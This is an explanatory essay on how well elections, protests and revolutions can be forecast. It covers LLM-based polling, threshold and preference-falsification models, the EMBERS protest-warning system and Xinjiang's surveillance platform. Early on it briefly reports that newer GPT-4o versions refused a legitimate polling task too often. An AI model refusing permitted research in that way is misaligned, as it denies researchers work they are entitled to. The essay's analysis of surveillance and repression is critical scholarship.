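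Some errors within groups were much larger. The poll estimated that Hispanic voters had moved 1.1 points towards Trump, while other polls averaged 18.9. For black voters, its estimate of 8.7 points almost matched the other polls' 8.4. The poll was therefore more useful for predicting Trump's win than for understanding it.

Access to enough posts for one poll cost only about $200, but the method depended on companies that could change their terms. Access to Twitter's data had been free in 2020. OpenAI released newer versions of GPT-4o during the campaign, but they refused the task too often, so Cerina kept using the old one.

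### Forecasting candidates in Finland

Another approach measures the popularity of candidates and needs no data about individual voters. Vepsäläinen (2026), in *Candidate vote prediction in open-list systems*, forecast the Finnish parliamentary election of April 2023. Finns vote for a candidate on a party's list. The party's total vote determines how many seats it wins, and its candidates with the most personal votes take those seats. Vepsäläinen therefore had to predict which 200 of the 2,424 candidates would win.

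Vepsäläinen trained a gradient boosting model on data from the 2015 and 2019 elections. Its inputs included each candidate's previous votes, campaign budget, Facebook likes and Twitter followers, and the party's previous vote share in the district. The model predicted personal votes, and a program then allocated seats by the official rules. He published the forecast 16 days before the election.

The model correctly named 150 of the 200 winners. Assuming that every sitting member who stood again would win gave 139 correct predictions. Only 170 members stood again, so this simple rule was right for 82% of the people it named, compared with 75% for the model. The model named more winners correctly in total because it also made predictions for the other 30 seats.

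A slightly corrected version of the model predicted the parties' national vote shares with an average error of 1.62 percentage points. Repeating the previous election's result gave an error of 1.82 points, and the polls had an error of 0.72. One of the model's largest errors was for the Greens, who were predicted to get 10.6% but got 7%. Vepsäläinen suggests that some of their supporters switched to larger parties to influence a close race. Data on followers and past votes would not show such a decision, but the polls captured part of the fall, putting the Greens at 8.7%.

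Previous personal votes had the largest influence on the model's predictions, followed by campaign budget and Facebook likes. But Vepsäläinen collected Facebook data differently for each election because the company restricted access, and the share of candidates who reported a budget fell from 92% in 2019 to 61% in 2023. A model trained on earlier campaigns may therefore make errors when it uses the same measures in a later one, as happened with flu searches.

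### Retweets and the map of the states

For *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected 543 million retweets and quote tweets about the 2020 American election, posted between December 2019 and February 2021. They scored each user from extreme left to extreme right by the news outlets whose stories the person shared. For each state, they then measured how often each kind of user shared stories from each kind of outlet.

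The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning users separated the states Biden won from those Trump won in 46 of 50 cases. The researchers could set the dividing line only because they knew the results. It was 2.88 left-leaning users for every right-leaning one, which shows how unrepresentative the users were.

A regression using seven sharing patterns correctly predicted the winner in 47 states. The strongest predictor of a large Republican margin was extreme-right users sharing extreme-right outlets. But the researchers had fitted this model to 38 of the same states. When they repeatedly left some states out of the fitting and predicted the margins in those states, the average R² was 0.45, and the correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.76.

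The data continued for three months after the vote and the researchers used the result to fit the model, so this was not a forecast. They didn't compare the model with the polls or the previous election. Five states had switched parties since 2016, so predicting that every state would vote for the same party again would have been right in 45 of 50. In Cerina and Duch's comparison, the 2016 results plus a uniform national change had a correlation of 0.99 with the 2020 margins. The 2016 margins alone would have had the same correlation, because adding the same number to every state doesn't change it.

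Li and colleagues show that sharing patterns reflect state politics, but these patterns would improve a forecast only if they revealed how a state had changed since its last election.

| Study | Published before the vote? | Result | Polls | Previous election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerina and Duch, US 2020 | No | 6-point error in state margins | 5 points, in a poll-based forecast | 3 points, with the true national change added |
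| Cerina, US 2024 | Yes | 50 of 51 winners; 7.3-point error in margins | Similar error on average | 45 of 51 winners |
| Vepsäläinen, Finland 2023 | Yes; model corrected later | 1.62-point error in party shares | 0.72 points | 1.82 points |
| Li and colleagues, US 2020 | No | 47 of 50 winners | Not compared | 45 of 50 winners |

The two forecasts published before the vote were more accurate than assuming the previous result would repeat, but neither clearly beat the polls. Polls have the advantage of asking people directly about a choice they are about to make, as the Dutch survey did about having children.

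### AI forecasters that use no profiles

General AI forecasters are language models, usually with added software that guides them through research and reasoning. They predict public events from public information, such as news, statistics and election polls, and need no profiles of individuals.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a forecaster's hit rate means little by itself, because anyone can be right every time by predicting that the sun will rise. Tournaments avoid this problem by giving competitors the same questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional human forecasters on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter.

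Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

Combining more bots made the forecasts worse. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, while a team of the best ten finished 0.26 points behind. Weaker bots may have added errors that many of them shared.

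The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. These comparisons show that a system can match expert forecasters on public events without detailed personal data. They cover many kinds of question, so they do not establish that AI forecasters can predict elections better than a good average of polls.

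It is less clear how well these systems make conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges. A campaign deciding where to spend money needs a similar forecast of how the result would change if it contacted one group of voters instead of another.

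## Why group outcomes can be hard to forecast even when individuals are well known

Errors in predicting individual voters can cancel out in an election total because most people vote without waiting to see what others do. In a riot, a strike or a protest, people watch each other before deciding whether to join. A wrong prediction about one person can then make the forecast wrong for everyone who would have followed them.

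### A crowd of 100 people

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how a group's behavior can be hard to forecast even when its members are well known. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Someone with little fear of arrest, for example, has a lower threshold than a cautious person.

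Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but the riot would end there because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters before joining.

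The effect of such a change depends on whose threshold it is and in which direction it moves.

| One change to the crowd | People who act |
|---|---:|
| None | 100 |
| Threshold 1 becomes 2 | 1 |
| Threshold 1 becomes 0 | 100 |
| Threshold 50 becomes 51 | 50 |

Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and a model predicts that these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The model is right about everyone except one person, whose threshold is 2 instead of 1. Its R² is about 0.99999, but it forecasts a riot of 100 people when only the person with a threshold of 0 acts.

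The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the spread of the curve increases, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold is the same throughout, so a survey that measured only people's average willingness to riot would miss the change.

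Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose each person in a city joins a riot once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 across the population. If crowds of 100 gather at random, about 37% contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nothing happens. In another 14%, one person acts and nobody follows. Everyone joins in only about 3%. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

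Friendships make the forecast harder still. Granovetter considers a person who will riot once half the crowd has, and who gives friends twice the weight of strangers. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, including 15 of this person's 20 friends, then counting each friend twice gives 63 out of 120, or 52.5%. The person joins, although a forecaster who knew only their threshold would expect them to wait.

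### How exact the data must be

Granovetter describes an early test of whether thresholds could be predicted well enough to be useful. David Dozier had records from 23 Korean villages of when each woman first used family planning. He used 18 villages to learn how thresholds varied with women's characteristics, then predicted thresholds and the resulting take-up in the other five. His forecasts were worse than those from ordinary regressions that ignored thresholds when he could explain less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when he could explain more than half, and many of the latter were almost exactly right.

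Dozier's result suggests that a forecaster can do well without near-perfect data, at least when the outcome is not close to a tipping point. But his task was easier because some of his predictors could not have been measured before the women made their decisions. Explaining half of the variation is also hard, given that the best held-out R² in the Fragile Families Challenge was 0.23.

Thresholds are harder to record than most traits because they depend on the situation as well as the person. The arrival of police can raise many people's thresholds within minutes and lower those of a few who want a confrontation. Researchers can infer thresholds from the order in which people joined, but only after the event.

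In Granovetter's model, people always act exactly when the crowd reaches their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the group already acting. The number m sets how closely people follow their thresholds. With m at 0.2, a person has a 50% chance of acting when L equals T, 88% when L is 10 percentage points above T and 12% when it is 10 points below. The new model also lets people drop out.

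This randomness made riots easier to predict when Macy and Evtushenko tested it on simulated groups of 100 drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at its tipping point. With strict thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With the random element, practically every group reached full participation within 25 steps, because sooner or later somebody acted early and filled the gap that would have stopped the riot.

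The effect of randomness depended on the group's size and how much its members wanted to act. Groups of 10 remained almost as unpredictable as before, while groups of 1,000 reached full participation within 10 steps. When people had little interest in acting, randomness made outcomes less predictable, and groups that would otherwise have done nothing sometimes rioted because someone acted unexpectedly. These simulations don't show which case is more common in real life, but they suggest that one misplaced threshold matters less in a large group with a strong shared interest than in Granovetter's square.

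### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

Thresholds are especially hard to observe when people hide what they want. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) says people engage in preference falsification when social or political pressure leads them to publicly express views that differ from their private ones. He uses this idea to explain why nobody foresaw some major revolutions that later seemed inevitable.

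In Kuran's model, a person's private view x runs from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's. The person publicly supports the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of people the person expects to support the opposition. F and f are the personal rewards, such as friendship and safety, for siding with the opposition and the government respectively, and each grows as its side gets larger. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private view. People ignore their own effect on who wins, because it is tiny.

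In one of Kuran's examples, public support for the opposition falls to zero if people expect it to be below 50%, but rises to 80% if they expect it to be higher. The opposition then becomes better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with foreign money. This lowers the tipping point to 20%, and if expected support exceeds that, everyone ends up supporting the opposition. As long as expectations stay below the tipping point, public opposition is zero in both situations, so an observer who sees only public behaviour can't tell that the government has become much weaker.

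The people themselves can't tell either. They know their own views and perhaps those of relatives and close friends, but everyone else seems loyal. Kuran's main case is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

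Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never* (1991). The paper cites a survey from early 1990 in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. Kuran also predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world, a prediction he later used as the title of an article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995).

The theory also explains why revolutions look obvious in hindsight. Once the old government has fallen, people reveal grievances they had hidden, and many exaggerate how early they turned against it. Historians then have plenty of evidence of discontent that nobody could see at the time. However, Kuran deliberately studied revolutions that nobody had anticipated, so his cases show how a revolution can come as a surprise but not how often that happens.

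Kuran's theory suggests that most people underestimate the opposition to the regime, but the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp argues from 1990 surveys that East German protesters had overestimated their chances of changing it. Both may be true, since the people who protest first are probably more optimistic than those who stay at home. The protesters also answered after they had won, so they may have remembered being more confident than they were.

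### Would private digital traces remove the surprise?

Kuran explains that citizens rarely poll each other about their private views because polling takes time and money and mostly benefits other people. A government or platform that already holds people's searches and messages needs much less of both, and those records may reveal opinions that people hide in public. GPT-4o could infer Americans' party from posts that did not look political, and a similar model might detect disloyalty in the same way. Even if the model misjudged some individuals, a rough estimate of how many people were discontented could show that a calm country was close to a tipping point.

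Some communist governments already had private information of this kind. Czechoslovakia's official pollsters produced a bulletin on public opinion, and according to a source quoted in *Now out of Never*, every issue carried the warning that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". The government still fell in 1989, but it may have understood the danger and been unable to prevent it, so its fall doesn't prove that the polls were useless.

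Digital traces may not do much better. In a repressive country, many survey answers are false. A model trained on people's claims of loyalty would predict who claims to be loyal, and testing it on held-out answers would not reveal the problem. People who think the government reads their messages can also lie in them.

Knowing people's private views would not be enough to predict how they will act in public. In another of Kuran's examples, 20% of people privately agree completely with the opposition, yet everyone publicly supports the government because nobody expects others to oppose it. A forecaster would also need to know what people expect others to do, and one large demonstration can change those expectations in an afternoon.

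Group outcomes also depend on accidents. Kuran describes how four groups filled the streets of Petrograd on the day the Russian Revolution of February 1917 began. People were queuing because of rumours of a food shortage, 20,000 workers had been locked out of an industrial complex, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for a distraction, and women were leaving their factories early to march for Women's Day. The regiments that normally protected the Tsar were at the front, and their inexperienced replacements fell apart when they met the crowds. The monarchy ended within days. Even someone who knew everyone's opinions perfectly in January could not have known from them that these events would coincide.

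*Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical models of how opinions spread. It reports that far more behavioural data is now available, but that this data can give indirect or biased information about opinions. Researchers are still working out how to connect the models more closely with data.

Digital traces are therefore more likely to reveal that a government is vulnerable than when it will fall. Forecasters may not even need individual data to see that vulnerability. In the 1980s, the sociologist Randall Collins used geography and military overstretch to predict that Soviet power would decline over the coming decades. He was right that the Soviet Union was weak, but it collapsed much sooner than his theory required.

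### Songs in eight parallel worlds

The Tsarina thought that very cold weather would have kept the Petrograd crowds at home. Nobody can test this by rerunning February 1917, but researchers can repeat smaller events. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked.

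The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while those in a world could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads. Because assignment was random, the eight audiences were alike on average, so any large differences between the worlds had to come from visitors influencing each other.

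A song's success varied more across these worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Popular songs also became more popular, and unpopular songs less popular. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them in a grid. For example, the song "Lockdown" ranked 26th among independent listeners, but came first in one world and 40th in another (Watts, 2007, *The New York Times*).

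Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A record company could have used the independent group to reject the weakest songs, but not to reliably pick the hit.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not eliminate the unpredictability of a song's success. I find this convincing for knowledge of the audience as a whole. But each of the experiment's worlds contained different people, who arrived in a different order, so someone who knew each visitor's taste, response to download counts and place in the queue might have predicted more. No record company has such information before a release, though it can watch early downloads and update its forecast.

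### Which party takes which side

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used the same design for politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. In two experiments with 4,581 people, they asked Democrats and Republicans for their opinions on issues. Unlike the control group, participants in the influence worlds could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far.

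The parties disagreed much more when people could see which party favored each position. But the larger the disagreement, the harder it was to predict which party would take which side. A position that Republicans supported and Democrats opposed in one group of participants could be supported by Democrats and opposed by Republicans in another. Macy and colleagues argue that early opinions can determine which side each party takes, after which people follow their party.

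A forecaster who knew everyone's party could therefore have predicted that the parties would divide, but not which side each would take. In the American voting studies, party identification was the best predictor of votes because everyone already knew which candidate belonged to which party. A new issue does not yet have that link to a party. The result probably applies less to issues such as abortion, where the parties took sides long ago.

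### Can a published forecast be correct?

People in these experiments reacted to what others had done, but people can also react to a forecast of what others will do. A poll may attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to her rival (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon (1954), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, proved that a published forecast can still be correct when people react to it.

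Let x be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote and R(x) the share she gets after people have read it. The forecast is correct if R(x) = x. Suppose she would receive 53% without a forecast, and that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% costs her half a point:

R(x) = 53 − 0.5(x − 50)

If a pollster publishes a forecast of 53% for a candidate and voters react to it, she gets 51.5% and the forecast is wrong. The pollster could instead allow for that reaction and publish 52%, in which case the candidate would get exactly 52%.

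The proof covers any continuous reaction, meaning one in which a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. The forecast x and the result R(x) must both lie between 0% and 100%, so the result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the difference R(x) − x therefore goes from zero or above to zero or below. Because the difference changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. Mathematicians call this forecast a fixed point.

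If a small change in a published forecast can make the result jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a candidate gets 49% whenever the forecast is above 50%, because her supporters stay at home, and 53% otherwise. The only possible results are 49% and 53%, but forecasting 49% produces 53% and forecasting 53% produces 49%, so every forecast is wrong.

The proof also allows more than one correct forecast. In Kuran's example with a tipping point at 20%, a forecast of either no opposition or total opposition would come true if everyone believed it. The forecaster's choice between them would therefore help determine the outcome.

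The main practical difficulty is that a pollster has to know how the public would react to every possible forecast. Ordinary polls measure what people intend to do, not how they would respond to a forecast they haven't seen.

### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

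Companies often respond to changed behaviour by retraining their models on new data. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if, roughly, people's behaviour changes only a little when the model changes and the measure of error has a suitably smooth, curved shape. The stable model is the best one for the behaviour it produces, though a different model might have produced behaviour that it could predict better.

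In the election example, whether a pollster can reach the correct forecast by repeated correction depends on how strongly voters react. Suppose each point the forecast is above 50% lowers the candidate's result by half a point. The pollster publishes 53%, sees that the result would be 51.5%, publishes that instead, and continues. The forecasts go 53, 51.5, 52.25, 51.875 and approach 52. Now suppose each point above 50% lowers the result by two points, and each point below raises it by two. There is still a correct forecast, 51%, but the same procedure gives 53, 47, 59 and 35, moving further from it each time.

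False information about popularity can also change behaviour. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' true popularity in a similar music market and showed it to 12,207 people. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered, so the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

### Win probabilities and turnout

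Election forecasts increasingly give each candidate's chance of winning, which can sound much more decisive than a share of the vote. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, the candidate's chance of winning is about 84%. In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that such probabilities made people more certain of the result and confused many of them. In a game where voting cost money, the probabilities also reduced voting.

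Evidence from real elections is mixed on whether information about the likely result affects turnout. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed American voters polls that suggested either a close race or a clear lead. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but had little effect on whether they voted. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, studied French overseas territories that used to vote after mainland exit polls had revealed the result. They estimated that knowing the result lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points.

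These studies tested different kinds of information. An exit poll after most of the country has voted leaves little doubt about the result, while a pre-election poll leaves plenty. Win probabilities may well discourage some voters, but the experiment that tested them directly used a game, so it can't show how many people stayed at home in a real election.

### Secret forecasts

A campaign or government that keeps its forecast secret prevents the public from reacting to it. If nobody inside acts on the forecast either, it can't affect the outcome. The forecaster can then predict what people will do without accounting for how they would respond to the forecast.

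Most organisations that pay for forecasts intend to use them, and doing so can change the outcome. A campaign that expects to lose a district may send more volunteers there, and a police force that expects a riot may send more officers. Voters and protesters react to the volunteers and officers even if they never see the forecast. Acting on a forecast also makes it hard to score. If the police expect a riot and none occurs, the outcome alone can't show whether the forecast was wrong or the officers prevented the riot.

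## Forecasting and suppressing protest with personal data

The best-documented attempt to forecast protest despite these difficulties is EMBERS, a system that American universities and companies built to warn of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. From November 2012 it emailed each warning to IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, which funded the project, so the EMBERS team could not adjust a forecast once it knew what had happened. A separate organisation, MITRE, compiled a list of protests reported in newspapers and scored the warnings against it.

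### From posts and news to a warning

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system combined five models. One searched news sites, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another used regression to link unrest to daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates and the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online. A third started with words such as "protest" and "march" and added words that appeared alongside them on Twitter, so that it could identify new grievances. In 2014 it detected Venezuelan protests over a toilet paper shortage, according to *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016). A fourth measured how tweets on a topic spread from users to their followers. The fifth used no current posts and predicted that the recent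 pattern of protests would continue.

Together they produced about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, their reason and a probability. A warning counted as correct if it named the right country, came before the newspaper report and gave a date within seven days of the real one. A stricter test also required the predicted place to be within 300 kilometres of the actual one. Each protest could match only one warning.

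Correct warnings then received a quality score out of 4, with up to one point each for the date, the place, the type of protest and the group. Suppose EMBERS predicted that teachers would march peacefully over pay in one city, and they did so two days after the predicted date in another city in the same state. The warning would lose two sevenths of a point for the date and a third of a point for the place, and score 3.38. The average in 2014 was 3.11, so the average correct warning was somewhat less exact than this one.

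Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that EMBERS had a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.82 and an average lead time of 8.9 days. It predicted every listed protest in Brazil, but more than half of its warnings there were false alarms. In Colombia 94% of its warnings were correct, but it missed 41% of the protests. Lead time was measured to the newspaper report rather than the protest itself, so police or shopkeepers would have had slightly less notice.

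Muthiah and colleagues give the results over three years, along with the targets that IARPA had set for the end of the third.

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Lead time (days) | 3.9 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 7 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

These are good scores for forecasts made in advance, but much of the success came from the regularity of protest. In a comparison of five models over one month, none did better than the one that used only the record of past protests, which had an average quality of 3.0. In months with major uprisings, such as June 2013, the full system scored nearly half a point higher than a similar forecast based on past rates, but in ordinary months the two did about equally well.

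Much of the rest came from reading announcements. The largest protests usually need organisers, who have to tell people where and when to turn up. Removing social media, which left the news and other sources, raised average lead time by 30% but cut recall by a third. Keeping only social media cut lead time by 55% and recall by 14%. The news was therefore better for early notice and Twitter for catching more of the protests, and neither use requires a profile of any individual.

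### The large protests that EMBERS missed

In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the biggest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS tracked the growing number of protests quite accurately, which the 2014 paper presents as a success, but it missed the beginning, as Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge. About 68% of its warnings in this period came from the model that looks for announcements of protests, which could work only once people were making them.

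Two later failures had more ordinary causes. On 1 December 2014, the anniversary of the president's inauguration, Mexicans demonstrated in many cities over the disappearance of 43 students. EMBERS had predicted a nationwide protest that day, but not its size or the cities involved. Protesters were writing the date as "#1Dmx", which the software didn't recognise. In March 2015 about a million Brazilians demanded the removal of their president, and EMBERS didn't predict how sharply the number of protests would rise. Its engineers had recently changed the software that reads dates, and the rules they had translated from Spanish into Portuguese didn't work properly.

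Engineers can fix errors like these, but forecasting the start of the 2013 protests is harder. Muthiah and colleagues point out that a forecaster would need to know about the underlying anger and predict which events will set it off. Many cities raise bus fares without a revolt. If people join because others have joined, as in Granovetter's threshold model, whether a fare rise leads to a revolt may depend on details that no news feed contains.

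The quality score also gave no points for the number of people, so a march of 200 teachers and a march of 200,000 could count equally. A system could therefore meet most of its targets and still miss the few large protests that a government would most want to know about.

*A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found the same contrast between the start of an uprising and its course. It tested two machine learning models on the 2024 protests that brought down the Bangladeshi government. Both models did well at forecasting the next day's protest activity from the record up to that day. The best predictor was recent state violence against protesters, followed by the number of recent events and the number of deaths. But the researchers ran the test afterwards, on an uprising they already knew had happened, and forecasting the next day's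 protests during a revolution is much easier than forecasting the revolution a month before.

Researchers are still working out how much text improves on simpler forecasts. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) found no earlier evaluation of whether forecasts that use press reports predict roadblocks in Bolivia, a common form of protest there, better than a model of trends and seasons.

China's government can also learn about unrest from public posts. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) studied 13.2 billion posts made on the microblogging service Sina Weibo from 2009 to 2013. Millions of them discussed protests, and such posts helped to predict specific events. The authorities could have deleted these posts, but censors generally did not target local unrest, according to a finding by the same researchers cited in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). One explanation is that the central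 government learns from such posts about problems that local officials would prefer to hide.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Public posts can show where trouble is likely, but a state that wants to stop particular people needs records about individuals. The most extreme known example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. In 2018 the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and hired a Berlin security company to reverse-engineer it. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), is unusually good evidence of what officials had to record and investigate. It has less evidence of how the platform processed the data, because the researchers could not log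 in or examine the central system.

Officials used the app to enter details such as a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious activities. The platform added the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and data from cameras and checkpoints. It then sent officers to investigate people for many kinds of lawful behaviour:

- using more electricity than "normal"
- avoiding the front door or not socialising with neighbours
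- using a phone registered to someone else
- using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks
- giving money to a mosque
- leaving their registered area without permission or staying abroad "too long"
- being related to someone who had a new phone number or foreign contacts

CETC, the state-owned company that built the platform, had announced a big data program to predict terrorism. But much of the platform seems to have used simple "if A, then B" rules. For example, if a car's driver was not its registered owner, an officer had to investigate the driver. Such a rule detects a mismatch between two records but does not estimate whether the person will do anything violent.

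After an alert, an officer might question the person or their relatives, search their phone and record whether they seemed suspicious. The person could be banned from entering public places or leaving the area, put under house arrest, imprisoned, or detained indefinitely in a "political education" camp. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a leaked spreadsheet that gives the reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged. One woman was listed for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Other reasons included repeatedly switching off a phone, being "generally untrustworthy" and having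 been born after the 1980s.

The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but did not accuse any of these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative. The authorities accused the rest, roughly 2% of all detainees, of downloading or sharing extremist material themselves. The list shows how little evidence officials needed to detain someone, but it covers only people they detained, so it can't be used to calculate how often the platform raised false alarms.

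### Why repression can tolerate so many errors

Suppose that 1,000 people in a region of a million would organise a protest if left alone, and that a model flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 800 organisers and 49,950 other people, so only about 1.6% of those flagged would be organisers. The list would be a poor forecast of who will organise a protest, but a government that detained all 50,750 people on it would still remove 80% of the organisers.

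Whether a government would do that depends on how it weighs the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a person is an organiser, M the cost to the government of leaving an organiser free and F the cost of detaining someone who isn't one. Detention looks worthwhile to the government if

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

According to a traditional legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, a court should be at least 91% sure of guilt before convicting. A ruler who thinks that missing an organiser is 100 times worse than detaining the wrong person would consider it worthwhile to detain anyone with more than a 1% chance of being an organiser. A model that is useless to the court can therefore be adequate for the ruler.

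Courts, journalists and elections raise F, because they make officials answer for mistakes. In Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch found that police and other officials decided alone whom to detain, and that detainees had no lawyer or trial. Quotas lowered F further, because an official with a quota benefits from a false alarm. An official who had worked with the platform said that once each area had an arrest quota, he and his colleagues detained drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism.

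A state can sometimes identify its opponents from existing records, without inferring anything. Venezuela's government under Hugo Chávez obtained the names of several million voters who had signed a petition to remove him, and gave officials a searchable program containing the names. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, cites research finding that the earnings of the people identified fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Similarly, police can use facial recognition after a demonstration to identify who was there without having to predict who will come next time.

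Fear of surveillance also deters people whom the state never investigates. A Xinjiang resident told Human Rights Watch that people were frightened because they didn't know which apps or web pages the police considered unlawful. Many interviewees said they avoided writing anything of substance to their contacts. This caution depends on what people believe the police can detect, so a system that works badly can still deter them if they think it works well.

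Deterrence still requires some accuracy, however. If the state punishes a share h of protesters and a share f of people who stay at home, protesting raises a person's risk by h − f. With h at 30% and f at 1%, the risk rises by 29 percentage points. If both are 30%, staying at home offers no protection, so the threat gives nobody a reason to obey. Xu similarly argues that targeted repression deters better than indiscriminate repression. A model can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags and still deter protest, provided it flags only a small share of those who obey.

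### Arrests and public spending after digital surveillance

Xu, a political scientist, argues that an authoritarian government that can't identify its determined opponents has to keep the moderate ones content with welfare and public services. Once surveillance reveals who the determined opponents are, arresting them is cheaper. He therefore predicts that surveillance leads to more arrests of activists and less spending on everyone else.

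Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that reached different places at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list bought a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the local police received an alert and could stop them from travelling. The second phase added street cameras. Xu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in places that have a new system with changes over the same period in places that don't. The method can isolate the system's effect if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

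About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. Afterwards, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by about 12% more in the counties that had the system. A second method, which adjusted for each county's spending in the previous year, gave an increase of 4%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower limits.

To estimate the effect of the cameras, Xu compared 660 pilot counties with the rest, using records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. The cameras added about 0.1 political prisoners per county each year, or one for every ten counties. The average was 0.13, so Xu describes this as nearly doubling arrests. The result held when he left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were most common.

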